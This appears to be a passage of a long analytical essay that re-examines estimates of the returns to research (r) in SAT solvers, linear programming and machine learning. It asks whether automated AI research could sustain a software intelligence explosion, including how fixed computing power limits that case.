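Erdil and colleagues have a much weaker basis for their SAT solver figure. Fichte and colleagues report in their abstract that progress in algorithms had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer hardware doubles every two years, and concluded that SAT solvers also doubled in efficiency every two years, or grew by 35 per cent a year. That is a gain of about 1,400-fold over their period, 1997 to 2018.

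Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, and a solver that uses one processor core doesn't speed up in proportion. Koch and colleagues tested computers similar to those in the SAT experiment, a Pentium III and a processor from about 2019, and the newer one was about 20 times as fast, not 1,000 times. If the same applies to SAT solvers, a tie between software and hardware means that software also improved about 20-fold in 20 years. Its efficiency would then have doubled every 4.6 years, less than half the assumed rate.

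The factor of 20 comes from linear programming code, so it is only a rough guide. The Pentium III in the SAT experiment was also slower, which would make the hardware gain larger. The words "at least" and the poor fit between modern solvers and old machines are further reasons to think the gain was larger. But getting from 20 back to 1,000 would take a very large correction.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input using OpenAlex, a free catalogue that labels academic papers by topic. They counted the different people who had published papers labelled "boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming". Their naive estimates of r, 4.17 for SAT solvers and 1.51 for linear programming, imply that the number of researchers grew by about 8.3 per cent a year for SAT solvers and 7.3 per cent for linear programming.

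With the slower hardware figure and the same author counts, the naive estimate for SAT solvers falls from 4.17 to about 1.8. For linear programming, the choice of measurement can move the estimate a long way in the other direction:

| Efficiency measure | Gain | Doubling time | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs that old and new solvers can both solve | 9-fold in 20 years | 6.3 years | 1.5 |
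| Mixed-integer programs that both can solve | 50-fold in 20 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 |
| Mixed-integer programs, with failures counted as 24 hours | 335-fold in 20 years | 2.4 years | 4.0 |
| Mixed-integer programs in an older benchmark | 2-fold every 13 months for 21 years | 1.1 years | 8.8 |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which charts successive releases of two commercial solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems. It covers a different period, so the author counts may not match, and the estimate of 8.8 is only illustrative. The first two rows come from the same experiment on the same computer, and both describe what people in the field would call linear programming research, yet the naive r is 1.5 in one and 2.7 in the other.

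Whether the author count should be compared with progress on linear programs or on mixed-integer programs is unclear. Most improvements to mixed-integer solvers don't speed up ordinary linear programs, but the researchers behind them may well publish under the linear programming label. If so, Erdil and colleagues counted these researchers' effort but left out much of the progress it produced.

The author count is also a flawed measure of research effort. A topic label doesn't distinguish people who design faster algorithms from people who use a solver to plan bus routes. The count may also miss much of the work on solvers, because it happens inside companies. Koch and colleagues couldn't identify which features had produced the speed-up, partly because commercial developers don't disclose everything they add. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists five solvers that Chinese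 companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, launched between 2019 and 2024. Some are already near the top of the public rankings, but the engineers who built them may hardly appear in OpenAlex.

Only the growth of the input affects r, so undercounting the input doesn't change r if the same proportion is missed every year. But the naive estimate for linear programming is above one by only a small margin. It would fall to one if effort actually grew by 11 per cent a year instead of 7.3.

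### A Bayesian update on a single number

A single growth rate can't identify the exponents of the Jones model. Erdil and colleagues first add luck to the equation:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is the original model. In the second, dW is a random shock that follows a bell curve, and σ sets its size. The equation now has four unknowns (θ, β, λ and σ), but the data for each field contain only one fact, which is that efficiency rose by a certain factor while the number of authors followed a known path. Infinitely many combinations of values would fit this fact perfectly.

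The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each combination is before one looks at the data. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed gain likely. For both λ and β, Erdil and colleagues chose a half-Cauchy distribution, which has the density

p(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x²)), for x above zero

λ and β have the same prior, with half of its probability below one and 5 per cent above 12.7. Before the update, their ratio, r, is therefore as likely to be above one as below, and its 90 per cent credible interval runs from 0.027 to 37.5.

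The starting range for r is so wide that even one observation narrows it a great deal. If r were 30 in linear programming, where the number of authors grew by 7.3 per cent a year, efficiency would tend towards growth of over 200 per cent a year. The solvers' efficiency grew by only 11 per cent a year, so values like 30 lose most of their weight. A computer carries out the update by drawing thousands of combinations of the four unknowns in proportion to their new weights.

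| | SAT solvers | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| β, median (90% credible interval) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) |
| λ, median (90% credible interval) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) |
| r, median (90% credible interval) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| Naive estimate of r | 4.17 | 1.51 |

The data constrain r much more tightly than either exponent. For SAT solvers, the top of the interval for r is about five times the bottom, compared with nearly thirty times for λ. The interval for r is wider in linear programming because the ninefold gain there could be the tail end of earlier, easier progress, which leaves the long-run rate uncertain. The medians are lower than the naive estimates, partly because the time scale Erdil and colleagues chose for their prior tends to make slow progress count as evidence of diminishing returns. They use the same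 method for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

For SAT solvers, the whole 90 per cent interval lies above one, yet Epoch AI's article on the results describes none of the medians as significantly above one. This caution is justified because the interval is based on a fixed two-year doubling time. It covers uncertainty about λ, β and chance, but not the possibility that the hardware improved 20-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Scaling the interval down in proportion to the corrected naive estimate of 1.8 gives a range of about 0.6 to 3.0.

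The median λ for SAT solvers, 2.14, is another reason for doubt. Economists usually cap λ at one. A value of 2.14 implies that doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress 4.4 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, and their own λ for Stockfish is 0.39.

The high λ comes largely from the method. Rapid efficiency growth with slow input growth requires a high ratio of λ to β. The prior gives similarly low probability to a very large λ and a very small β, so the posterior reaches that ratio partly through a higher λ and partly through a lower β. More than half of the posterior probability is on values of λ that most economists would reject. In linear programming, the median λ is also above one, but only slightly.

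If λ is at most one, an r of 3.54 requires a β of 0.28 or less. SAT research would then get harder only slowly, with each doubling of efficiency slowing progress by at most 18 per cent. That isn't impossible, but when β is so small, a twenty-year average growth rate is a poor guide to r, as it was for Stockfish.

### A second number for linear programming

Erdil and colleagues used one growth rate for linear programming, but the paper by Koch and colleagues contains another. It summarises older work by Robert Bixby, who found that better algorithms made the solver CPLEX about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001. Linear programming then gained only a factor of 9 in about 20 years. Progress slowed sharply while the number of researchers was presumably still growing.

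Two growth rates are enough to work out β for any given λ, if one ignores luck. The calculation uses the step form of the Jones equation from the Stockfish section, in which the rise in A^β is proportional to accumulated effort. Set efficiency to 1 in 1987, 1,000 in 2001 and 9,000 in 2021, and suppose that the number of authors grew by 7.3 per cent a year throughout. Then

(9,000^β − 1,000^β) / (1,000^β − 1) = S₂ / S₁

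where S₁ and S₂ are the accumulated effort, the integral of I^λ, in the first and second periods. If λ is 1, the second period had 5.1 times as much effort as the first. The equation then holds at β = 0.82, which makes r about 1.2. If λ is 0.5, the second period had only 2.7 times as much effort, β is 0.59 and r is about 0.85. The estimate crosses one when λ is about two-thirds, and smooth averages like these can't tell us whether λ is higher or lower than that.

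This calculation is rough because Bixby followed a single program, and the early years of a commercial product may have been unusually productive. He also used different test problems, and the number of authors may have grown faster before 2001, which would lower r. Still, the result is reassuringly close to the Bayesian median of 1.08, and it doesn't use any prior on β. The naive method would give 3.7 for the same 34 years.

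### Graphics processors and AI-written proofs

The measurements above stop around 2020. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver at that time used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. Simplex and interior-point methods work mostly with matrices that are almost entirely zeros, which GPUs handle poorly. Newer solvers use a different method that gradually approaches the answer, mostly by repeatedly multiplying matrices by vectors.

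In less than two years, this family of solvers gained nearly as much speed as the whole field had in the previous twenty. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) reports that, in tests on 383 linear programs, its GPU solver took two to four times as long as COPT, a leading commercial solver, to reach a less precise answer, and about six times as long to match COPT's precision. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a successor that runs about three to seven times as fast as the earlier GPU software on a standard set of 49 problems.

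That number would be misleading in the Jones model, because the family was young and started out behind other solvers. A GPU solver counts as progress for the field only if it beats the best existing solver. Even then, comparing times on a GPU with times on an ordinary processor mixes software progress with a change of hardware, and the input to the model should be the speed-up per unit of computing. The same issue arises with AI systems, which depend heavily on software written for particular chips.

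In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also settled some of the main theoretical questions in both fields. In November OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits its numbers have.

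The other result concerns the number of edges one must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. Hirsch asked early on whether n − d edges are always enough, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d would do as a limit. OpenAI's model showed that none does, a result discussed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026). The simplex method moves along edges, so for some families of linear programs the number of steps it needs grows faster than any polynomial in n and d, whichever route it takes.

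Both results concern the worst case, which solvers rarely meet, so neither changes how fast existing solvers run on the problems people actually solve. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, 2026) starts from the fact that the simplex method is much faster than theory can explain. Linear programming solvers also became nine times as fast during the same twenty years in which Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress as quite limited. The new algorithm will raise A only if someone turns it into a program that beats today's solvers.

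In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest SAT problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Interia GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the new method needs so much computing power that it has little practical effect for now.

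However, these proofs make author counts a less reliable measure of research effort. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI will seek no academic credit for its October results, and that the outside experts who write the explanatory papers will get the credit for those papers. Interia GeekWeek describes three researchers who spent ten days making the SAT proof readable. OpenAlex would therefore record those three authors but not the computing power used to find the proof.

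AI agents can also work on the solvers themselves, as in the 2025 SATLUTION project, where they rewrote the code of working SAT solvers. Any improvement they found would directly shorten running times. If AI agents do more of the research while analysts still count only human authors, analysts will increasingly undercount research effort, and their estimate of r will rise even if its true value hasn't changed.

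## Machine learning: vision, reinforcement learning and language models

Research on machine learning has grown far faster than research on solvers. The number of people publishing on SAT solvers took more than eight years to double, while the number publishing on deep learning for computer vision doubled about every 13 months between 2012 and 2022. Efficiency also grew quickly, so the estimates of r are moderate. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 1.44 for computer vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning, and a later estimate for language models is 1.89.

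As with the solvers, each estimate combines one average rate of efficiency growth with a count of researchers or papers. The three growth rates come from studies published between 2021 and 2024, whose data end before companies began training language models to reason at length. The current rate of efficiency growth is much less clear.

### Compute needed to recognise images

The simplest way to measure progress in training is to pick a level of accuracy and track how much compute it takes to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with one forty-fourth of the compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months.

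Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the measured pace of progress depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. They calculate that it could vary by about a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer designs seem to save little. But it may never reach a hard target, which makes the saving look unlimited.

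Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one equation to published results for more than a hundred image classifiers. Accuracy in this equation depends on effective data and effective compute, and effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is

0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A year of research raises the total by 0.159, as much as multiplying compute by 2.8 would. These central coefficients imply that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. The paper's headline estimate is a halving time of nine months, which means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4 months, or eightfold growth a year, to 25 months, or 1.4-fold.

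The passing years had no clear effect on effective data. In vision, then, better algorithms seem to have saved computation and not photographs.

### Experience needed to learn a game

The estimate for reinforcement learning uses sample efficiency. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines this as 1/S, where S is the number of samples of experience a system needs to reach a given score.

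Dorner's best-known estimate is that sample efficiency on 57 Atari video games doubled every 11 months. The target was the median score that DQN, a 2015 system, reached after training on 200 million frames of each game. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames later systems needed to match that score, then fitted an exponential curve to the best result available at each publication date. With stronger systems as the target, the doubling time was as long as 18 months. On tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies, it ranged from about 4 to 24 months.

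Progress on the games was uneven, with hardly any in 2016 and a burst in 2017 from a new family of methods. The best result Dorner found on the full set of games dates from 2018. Erdil and colleagues used the years from 2015 to 2019, so their growth rate is an average over both slow and fast periods.

Some of the gain also required more compute per frame, which sample efficiency does not measure. A system can learn more from each frame if it has a larger network or goes over the same frames several times. Halving the experience needed therefore does not necessarily halve the compute.

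### Compute needed to predict text

For language models, the usual target is a fixed loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a "scaling law", an empirical rule that relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and the amount of text D in its training data:

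L = a/N^p + b/D^q

The full law also has a constant for the loss that no model can remove, but they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They then let the effective values of N and D grow at constant rates, so a model trained a year later performs like an older model that was somewhat larger and trained on somewhat more text.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two savings multiply. If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and text every 12 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months. Ho and colleagues estimate that it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which later writers usually round to threefold.

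### From growth rates to r

When growth is steady, the naive estimate of r is the doubling time of the input divided by the doubling time of efficiency. In vision, that is 13 months divided by 9 months, or 1.45. In reinforcement learning, the number of authors doubled about every 18 months, which gives 1.66. Erdil and colleagues also applied the Bayesian method they used for the solvers, and the medians were very close to these naive estimates.

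Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but added language models and counted papers instead of authors. The table gives their results for vision and language as Tadepalli reports them. Their median for reinforcement learning is also above one. The doubling times for papers are inferred from the medians, assuming the medians are again close to the naive estimates, and are not published figures.

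| Branch | Efficiency doubles every | Input | Input doubles every | r, median (90% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (2024) | 9 months | authors | 13 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (2024) | 11 months | authors | 18 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Vision (2025) | 9 months | papers | about 11 months | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Language models (2025) | about 8 months | papers | 14 to 16 months | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |

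The estimate for vision fell from 1.44 to 1.26, although the OpenAlex labels and the method stayed the same. Both ends of the interval fell by about the same proportion as the median, as we would expect if the number of papers had grown about 14 per cent faster than the number of authors. The most likely explanation is that the average researcher was publishing more, so the drop is not new evidence about how hard it is to make progress in vision.

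Ho and Whitfill prefer to measure research input by counting papers because this gives productive researchers more weight. That is reasonable, but papers are partly an output of research. If researchers simply learn to write papers faster, measured input rises and the estimated r falls, even though nobody is working harder.

The interval for reinforcement learning is much wider than the one for vision, probably because its data cover only four years and about four doublings of efficiency. The vision data cover ten years and thirteen doublings, so chance affects that estimate less.

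But all these intervals are too narrow, because the method treats each doubling time as exact. Replacing the nine-month doubling time for vision with the ends of its 95 per cent interval gives naive estimates of 3.3 and 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the naive estimate ranges from 1.0 to 1.8, depending on which old system is chosen as the one to match. The median λ is above one in both branches of the 2024 study, as it is for SAT solvers. Ho and Whitfill concede that such values are unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is still informative when the separate exponents are not.

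### How fast is efficiency growing now?

Central estimates for recent language models range from about threefold to twentyfold a year, and the intervals around them are wider still.

The threefold figure from Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. It looks less secure than it did in 2024. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay published by Epoch AI. With updated data, he gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. He also accepts an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill. The study assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth faster or slower, possibly as much as nine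 times slower.

Tadepalli lists two other estimates near 3.5. One, from work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker on the length of tasks that AI can complete, is about 3.6-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. The other comes from *The Price of Progress*, which tracks the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that cost fell 3.2-fold a year. The second estimate is more relevant here because it concerns runtime efficiency, as the threshold argument requires. However, it covers only a small number of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and it uses prices as a proxy for computation.

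Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It is higher partly because it includes post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Much of the support comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale of capability. Its main statistical model gives sixfold a year, and a simpler regression gives twentyfold. A third method, which directly compares older models with newer ones that match them using less training compute, gives about tenfold.

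Direct comparisons of this kind can be badly wrong when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 240-million-fold a year. Ho treats such cases as outliers and relies on the middle of the range. He is somewhat reassured by a comparison over a longer period. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

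*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed and much easier target, the loss of GPT-2. It reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper still lists the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

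The pace of progress may also have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps only in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Capability also rises with compute, so this need not mean that efficiency grew faster. If it did, that would undermine any estimate of r that assumes a constant rate from 2012 to the present.

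### Gains that depend on scale

All the rates above are based on the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by the estimates of Ho and colleagues.

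They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. From other papers, they estimated that innovations they did not test add less than another tenfold gain. The total at small scale is therefore below 100-fold in 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

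The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the leading models of 2023 and credit the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at scale, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain, or 2.5-fold a year, that they set out to explain.

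As Ho says in his essay, this is an extreme extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations to models trained with 10^23. The GPT-2 figure from Cunningham and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with slow progress at modest scales, though it measures time instead of operations and concerns a slightly later period.

But one set of experiments is not the only reason to think that scale matters. Erdil and Besiroglu had already suggested it for vision, citing an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Transformer only as much compute as a famous network from 1989, and it performed poorly. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time. These fitted almost as well as their preferred equation, so their data could not show whether it does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not show this either, because it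 lacked starting models of sufficiently different sizes.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, some of the gains that seem to come from research come from buying more computers. The Transformer was introduced in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, which rose about fourfold a year, so the efficiency of language models relative to an LSTM would have kept rising after 2017 even without new ideas. The other improvements in this accounting together amount to less than a tenfold gain over the first Transformers by 2023. Even if all of them came after 2017, that is less than 1.5-fold a year.

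This matters for a software intelligence explosion because the scenario holds hardware fixed. An automated laboratory would keep the advantage that Transformers have at today's scale, but that advantage would stop growing, so further gains would have to come from new ideas.

One of the rates that Tadepalli uses, 9 per cent a year, goes further and includes only the 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale. That seems too strict, because the Transformer was a product of research, and a comparable discovery would bring gains immediately on the large computers that companies already own. The best measure for the closed loop would be the gain from new ideas at today's scale, but nobody has measured that directly.

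### Better data

A tenfold gain every year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the second would be nearly a million times as efficient as the first. Ho doubts that the visible differences between the two designs could explain a gain that large. He points instead to scale and to better training data, and takes the argument about data from the researcher Beren Millidge.

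Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now filter and rebalance the text, pay experts to write examples, and have other models generate material aimed at particular skills. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025, which gives some idea of the effort involved.

Training a model on another model's output can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model BERT while using 3 per cent of its training compute. However, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so part of the apparent gain comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger one.

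Nobody knows how much of the total comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates in other papers that data contributed up to a threefold gain, but considered them too uncertain to include in their total. Even a threefold gain would be a small part of a 22,000-fold gain. Their total stops in 2023, though, and covers only pre-training, so it is of little use for judging the recent years in which companies have spent billions on data. Some of the studies that Ho reviews tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. He concludes that both data and scale matter, but isn't sure that the numbers add up.

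If better data explains much of the gain, paper counts are a poor measure of the effort behind it. People who write examples for data companies rarely publish. Their work has probably grown faster than the research literature, so leaving it out would make the estimate of r too high. Ho and Whitfill note that AI systems could themselves filter data, check answers and write new problems, so the closed loop might still work, and a data-driven explosion is at least conceivable.

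### What these rates do to r

The published estimate of r for language models, 1.89, assumes that efficiency grows roughly threefold a year. If the growth in papers is held fixed, r is proportional to the logarithm of that factor, so tenfold growth a year would give an r of 1.89 × ln 10 / ln 3, or about 4.0.

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | r for language models | 90% interval, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
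| 1.5-fold | Upper limit at small scale | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 2.1-fold | Reconstruction at the scale of 2023's leading models | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| 3-fold | Published estimate | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 4.0 | 2.2 to 6.7 |

The estimate of r reaches one when efficiency grows about 1.8-fold a year. Every headline estimate of the current growth rate is higher than that, but the rates at small scale and measured against the first Transformers are lower. The disagreement about r in language models is therefore largely about what should count as efficiency.

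Ho writes that moving from threefold to tenfold growth should raise r "several-fold". With input growth fixed, r only slightly more than doubles, because it compares numbers of doublings, and threefold growth is 1.6 doublings while tenfold growth is 3.3. He also thinks that dependence on scale pushes the other way, and on balance he now considers an explosion less likely than before.

The last row also combines figures from different periods. The tenfold figure is a guess about recent progress, while the growth in papers comes from a longer period in which efficiency may have grown more slowly. A fair calculation would use the growth of research effort over the same years as the tenfold figure.

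### Whose research counts?

Ideas regularly cross from one branch of machine learning to another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. They came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. The Transformer came from language research, and several of the later image classifiers in the study by Erdil and Besiroglu use it. Counting only language papers or only vision papers therefore misses some of the research that contributed to that field's progress.

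As with the solvers, leaving out some research effort biases r only if that effort grew at a different rate from the effort counted. The published r is too high if the omitted effort grew faster and too low if it grew more slowly.

The effect is probably modest in this case. The medians in the first table imply that vision papers doubled about every 11 months and language papers about every 14. If vision research supplied half of the effort behind language models, which is a very generous assumption, r for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. Adding older and slower-growing fields, such as statistics or optimization, would raise r.

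The choice of labels may matter more. For vision and language, the analysts counted only papers also labeled "deep learning". That literature was tiny in 2012, so it grew very fast, and fast input growth lowers r. For reinforcement learning, they counted papers from the whole field, which was decades old, although Dorner measured only deep learning systems. A narrower count would probably have grown faster and given an r below 1.58. The higher median for reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that returns to research are higher there than in vision.

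Companies' unpublished work raises a similar difficulty. According to Ho and Whitfill, AI companies have been almost doubling their staff each year, which is faster than the implied growth in language papers. Including these staff would make the input grow faster and lower r. Adding academic researchers to a count of company staff would have the opposite effect, because academia has grown more slowly. One reason to leave academics out, which Ho and Whitfill mention, is that ideas from outside the large companies may be much less useful if they fail at the scale of the largest models.

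Some of the error cancels for the years up to 2023, because Ho and colleagues could include only models whose size and amount of training data they knew, so their measure of progress also misses much of the companies' secret work. The tenfold estimate relies much more on recent commercial models. Dividing it by the growth in published papers counts the companies' progress but omits much of the effort that produced it, so the r of 4.0 is probably too high even if the tenfold rate is right.

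## Estimates from AI companies' staff and computing power

Counts of papers leave out the unpublished work of AI companies and the expensive chips on which they run experiments. Three estimates since 2025 therefore use company staff as the measure of research input, and two of them add computing power. The three estimates are 0.96, 1 and 1.07.

The Stockfish estimate also counts computing power as effort, since its input is tests run by machines. But this is a problem for the threshold argument, which holds computing power fixed. If research needs computing power as well as thinking, an r near one is not enough for the argument to hold.

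### Weighing chips against people

Suppose a company's staff doubles in a year while the computing power it uses for research quadruples. To say how much its research input grew, the accounting method averages the two growth rates, weighted by spending:

g_I = s_K g_K + s_L g_L

K is computing power, L is staff, and s_K and s_L are their shares of the research budget. A company that spends half its budget on each would have increased its research input 2.8-fold. As in the naive estimates for other fields, r is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by g_I.

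Strictly, the weights should be elasticities. The elasticity of research to computing power is the percentage by which research effort rises when computing power rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. Nobody can observe it directly, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it equals computing power's share of spending if companies minimise their costs. Such a company gets as much research from the last dollar spent on chips as from the last dollar spent on staff, because otherwise it could get more research for the same money by moving a dollar from one to the other. If chips take two-thirds of the budget and the company buys 1 per cent more of everything, two-thirds of the extra money goes on chips, so two-thirds of the extra research comes from them and the elasticity is 0.67. This assumes that doubling both inputs doubles research effort, which is harmless because λ accounts for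 any loss from duplicated work.

The shares mislead when a company can't buy what it wants at the going price. If it wants twice as many good researchers at current salaries but can't find them, each researcher is worth more than they cost, and the wage bill understates the weight of labour. A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Managers may also misjudge what helps, in which case the shares reflect only their beliefs. Finally, the shares describe the present mix of inputs and may change completely if AI systems multiply research labour a thousandfold.

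### OpenAI's accounts

Ho and Whitfill applied this method to OpenAI for the years since it released ChatGPT in late 2022. They give growth rates in log points, where growth of 1.1 log points a year means a quantity is multiplied by e^1.1, or about three, each year.

| Quantity | Growth in log points per year | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0 |
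| OpenAI's spending on computing | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

The weights come from a single year's budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, so computing had a share of 59 per cent. A more elaborate calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their shares in the company and a wider range of research costs, gives about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill take the average, 0.67:

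g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The choice of weight hardly affects this result, because staff and computing grew at fairly similar rates. The value of r is 0.99 with a weight of 59 per cent and 0.93 with 75 per cent. The disputed rate of efficiency progress matters far more, since tenfold efficiency growth a year would raise r to 2.0.

The input for computing growth also looks too low, because it measures growth in spending and a dollar buys more computing each year. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, a figure Tadepalli cites for AI hardware, the amount of computing grew by about 1.56 log points a year and r falls to 0.83.

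### What fixed computing power does to r

These values of r describe a period in which staff and computing power grew together. In the closed loop only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill's baseline for this case is the Cobb–Douglas form, in which research effort is proportional to K^0.67 L^0.33 and the elasticities never change. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and the condition for acceleration becomes

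(1 − s_K) r > 1

With a computing share of two-thirds, the left-hand side is one-third of r. Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to the estimates based on papers. The table also includes this correction for the earlier author counts.

| Estimate | r | r with computing power fixed | Upper end of the 90% interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, authors | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Reinforcement learning, authors | 1.58 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
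| Vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| Language models, staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.32 | no interval published |

Every central estimate is now below one, and most are far below. The weight on computing barely affected r itself, but it greatly affects the corrected figure. With OpenAI's growth rates, that figure is 0.40 if computing's share is 59 per cent and 0.23 if it is 75 per cent. It would exceed one only if the share were below about 16 per cent or if, with the share at two-thirds, efficiency were growing more than 31-fold a year.

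### Can thinking replace experiments?

In the Cobb–Douglas form, extra labour always helps, though less and less. The real relationship could be kinder than that or much harsher. A more general formula for research effort is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where γ is the weight on computing power and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of computing to staff when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs with an elasticity above one are substitutes, and those with an elasticity below one are complements.

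*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware in each case. In terms of r and β, the conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above one | r > 1 |
| Exactly one (Cobb–Douglas) | (1 − γ) r > 1 |
| Below one | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises |

The last row doesn't contain r. If the elasticity is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) K however many AI researchers there are. Near that ceiling, effort is practically constant, so the growth rate in the Jones equation is proportional to A^(−β). Each improvement then slows progress, even if r is five. Progress may speed up a great deal on the way to the ceiling, but the acceleration can't sustain itself.

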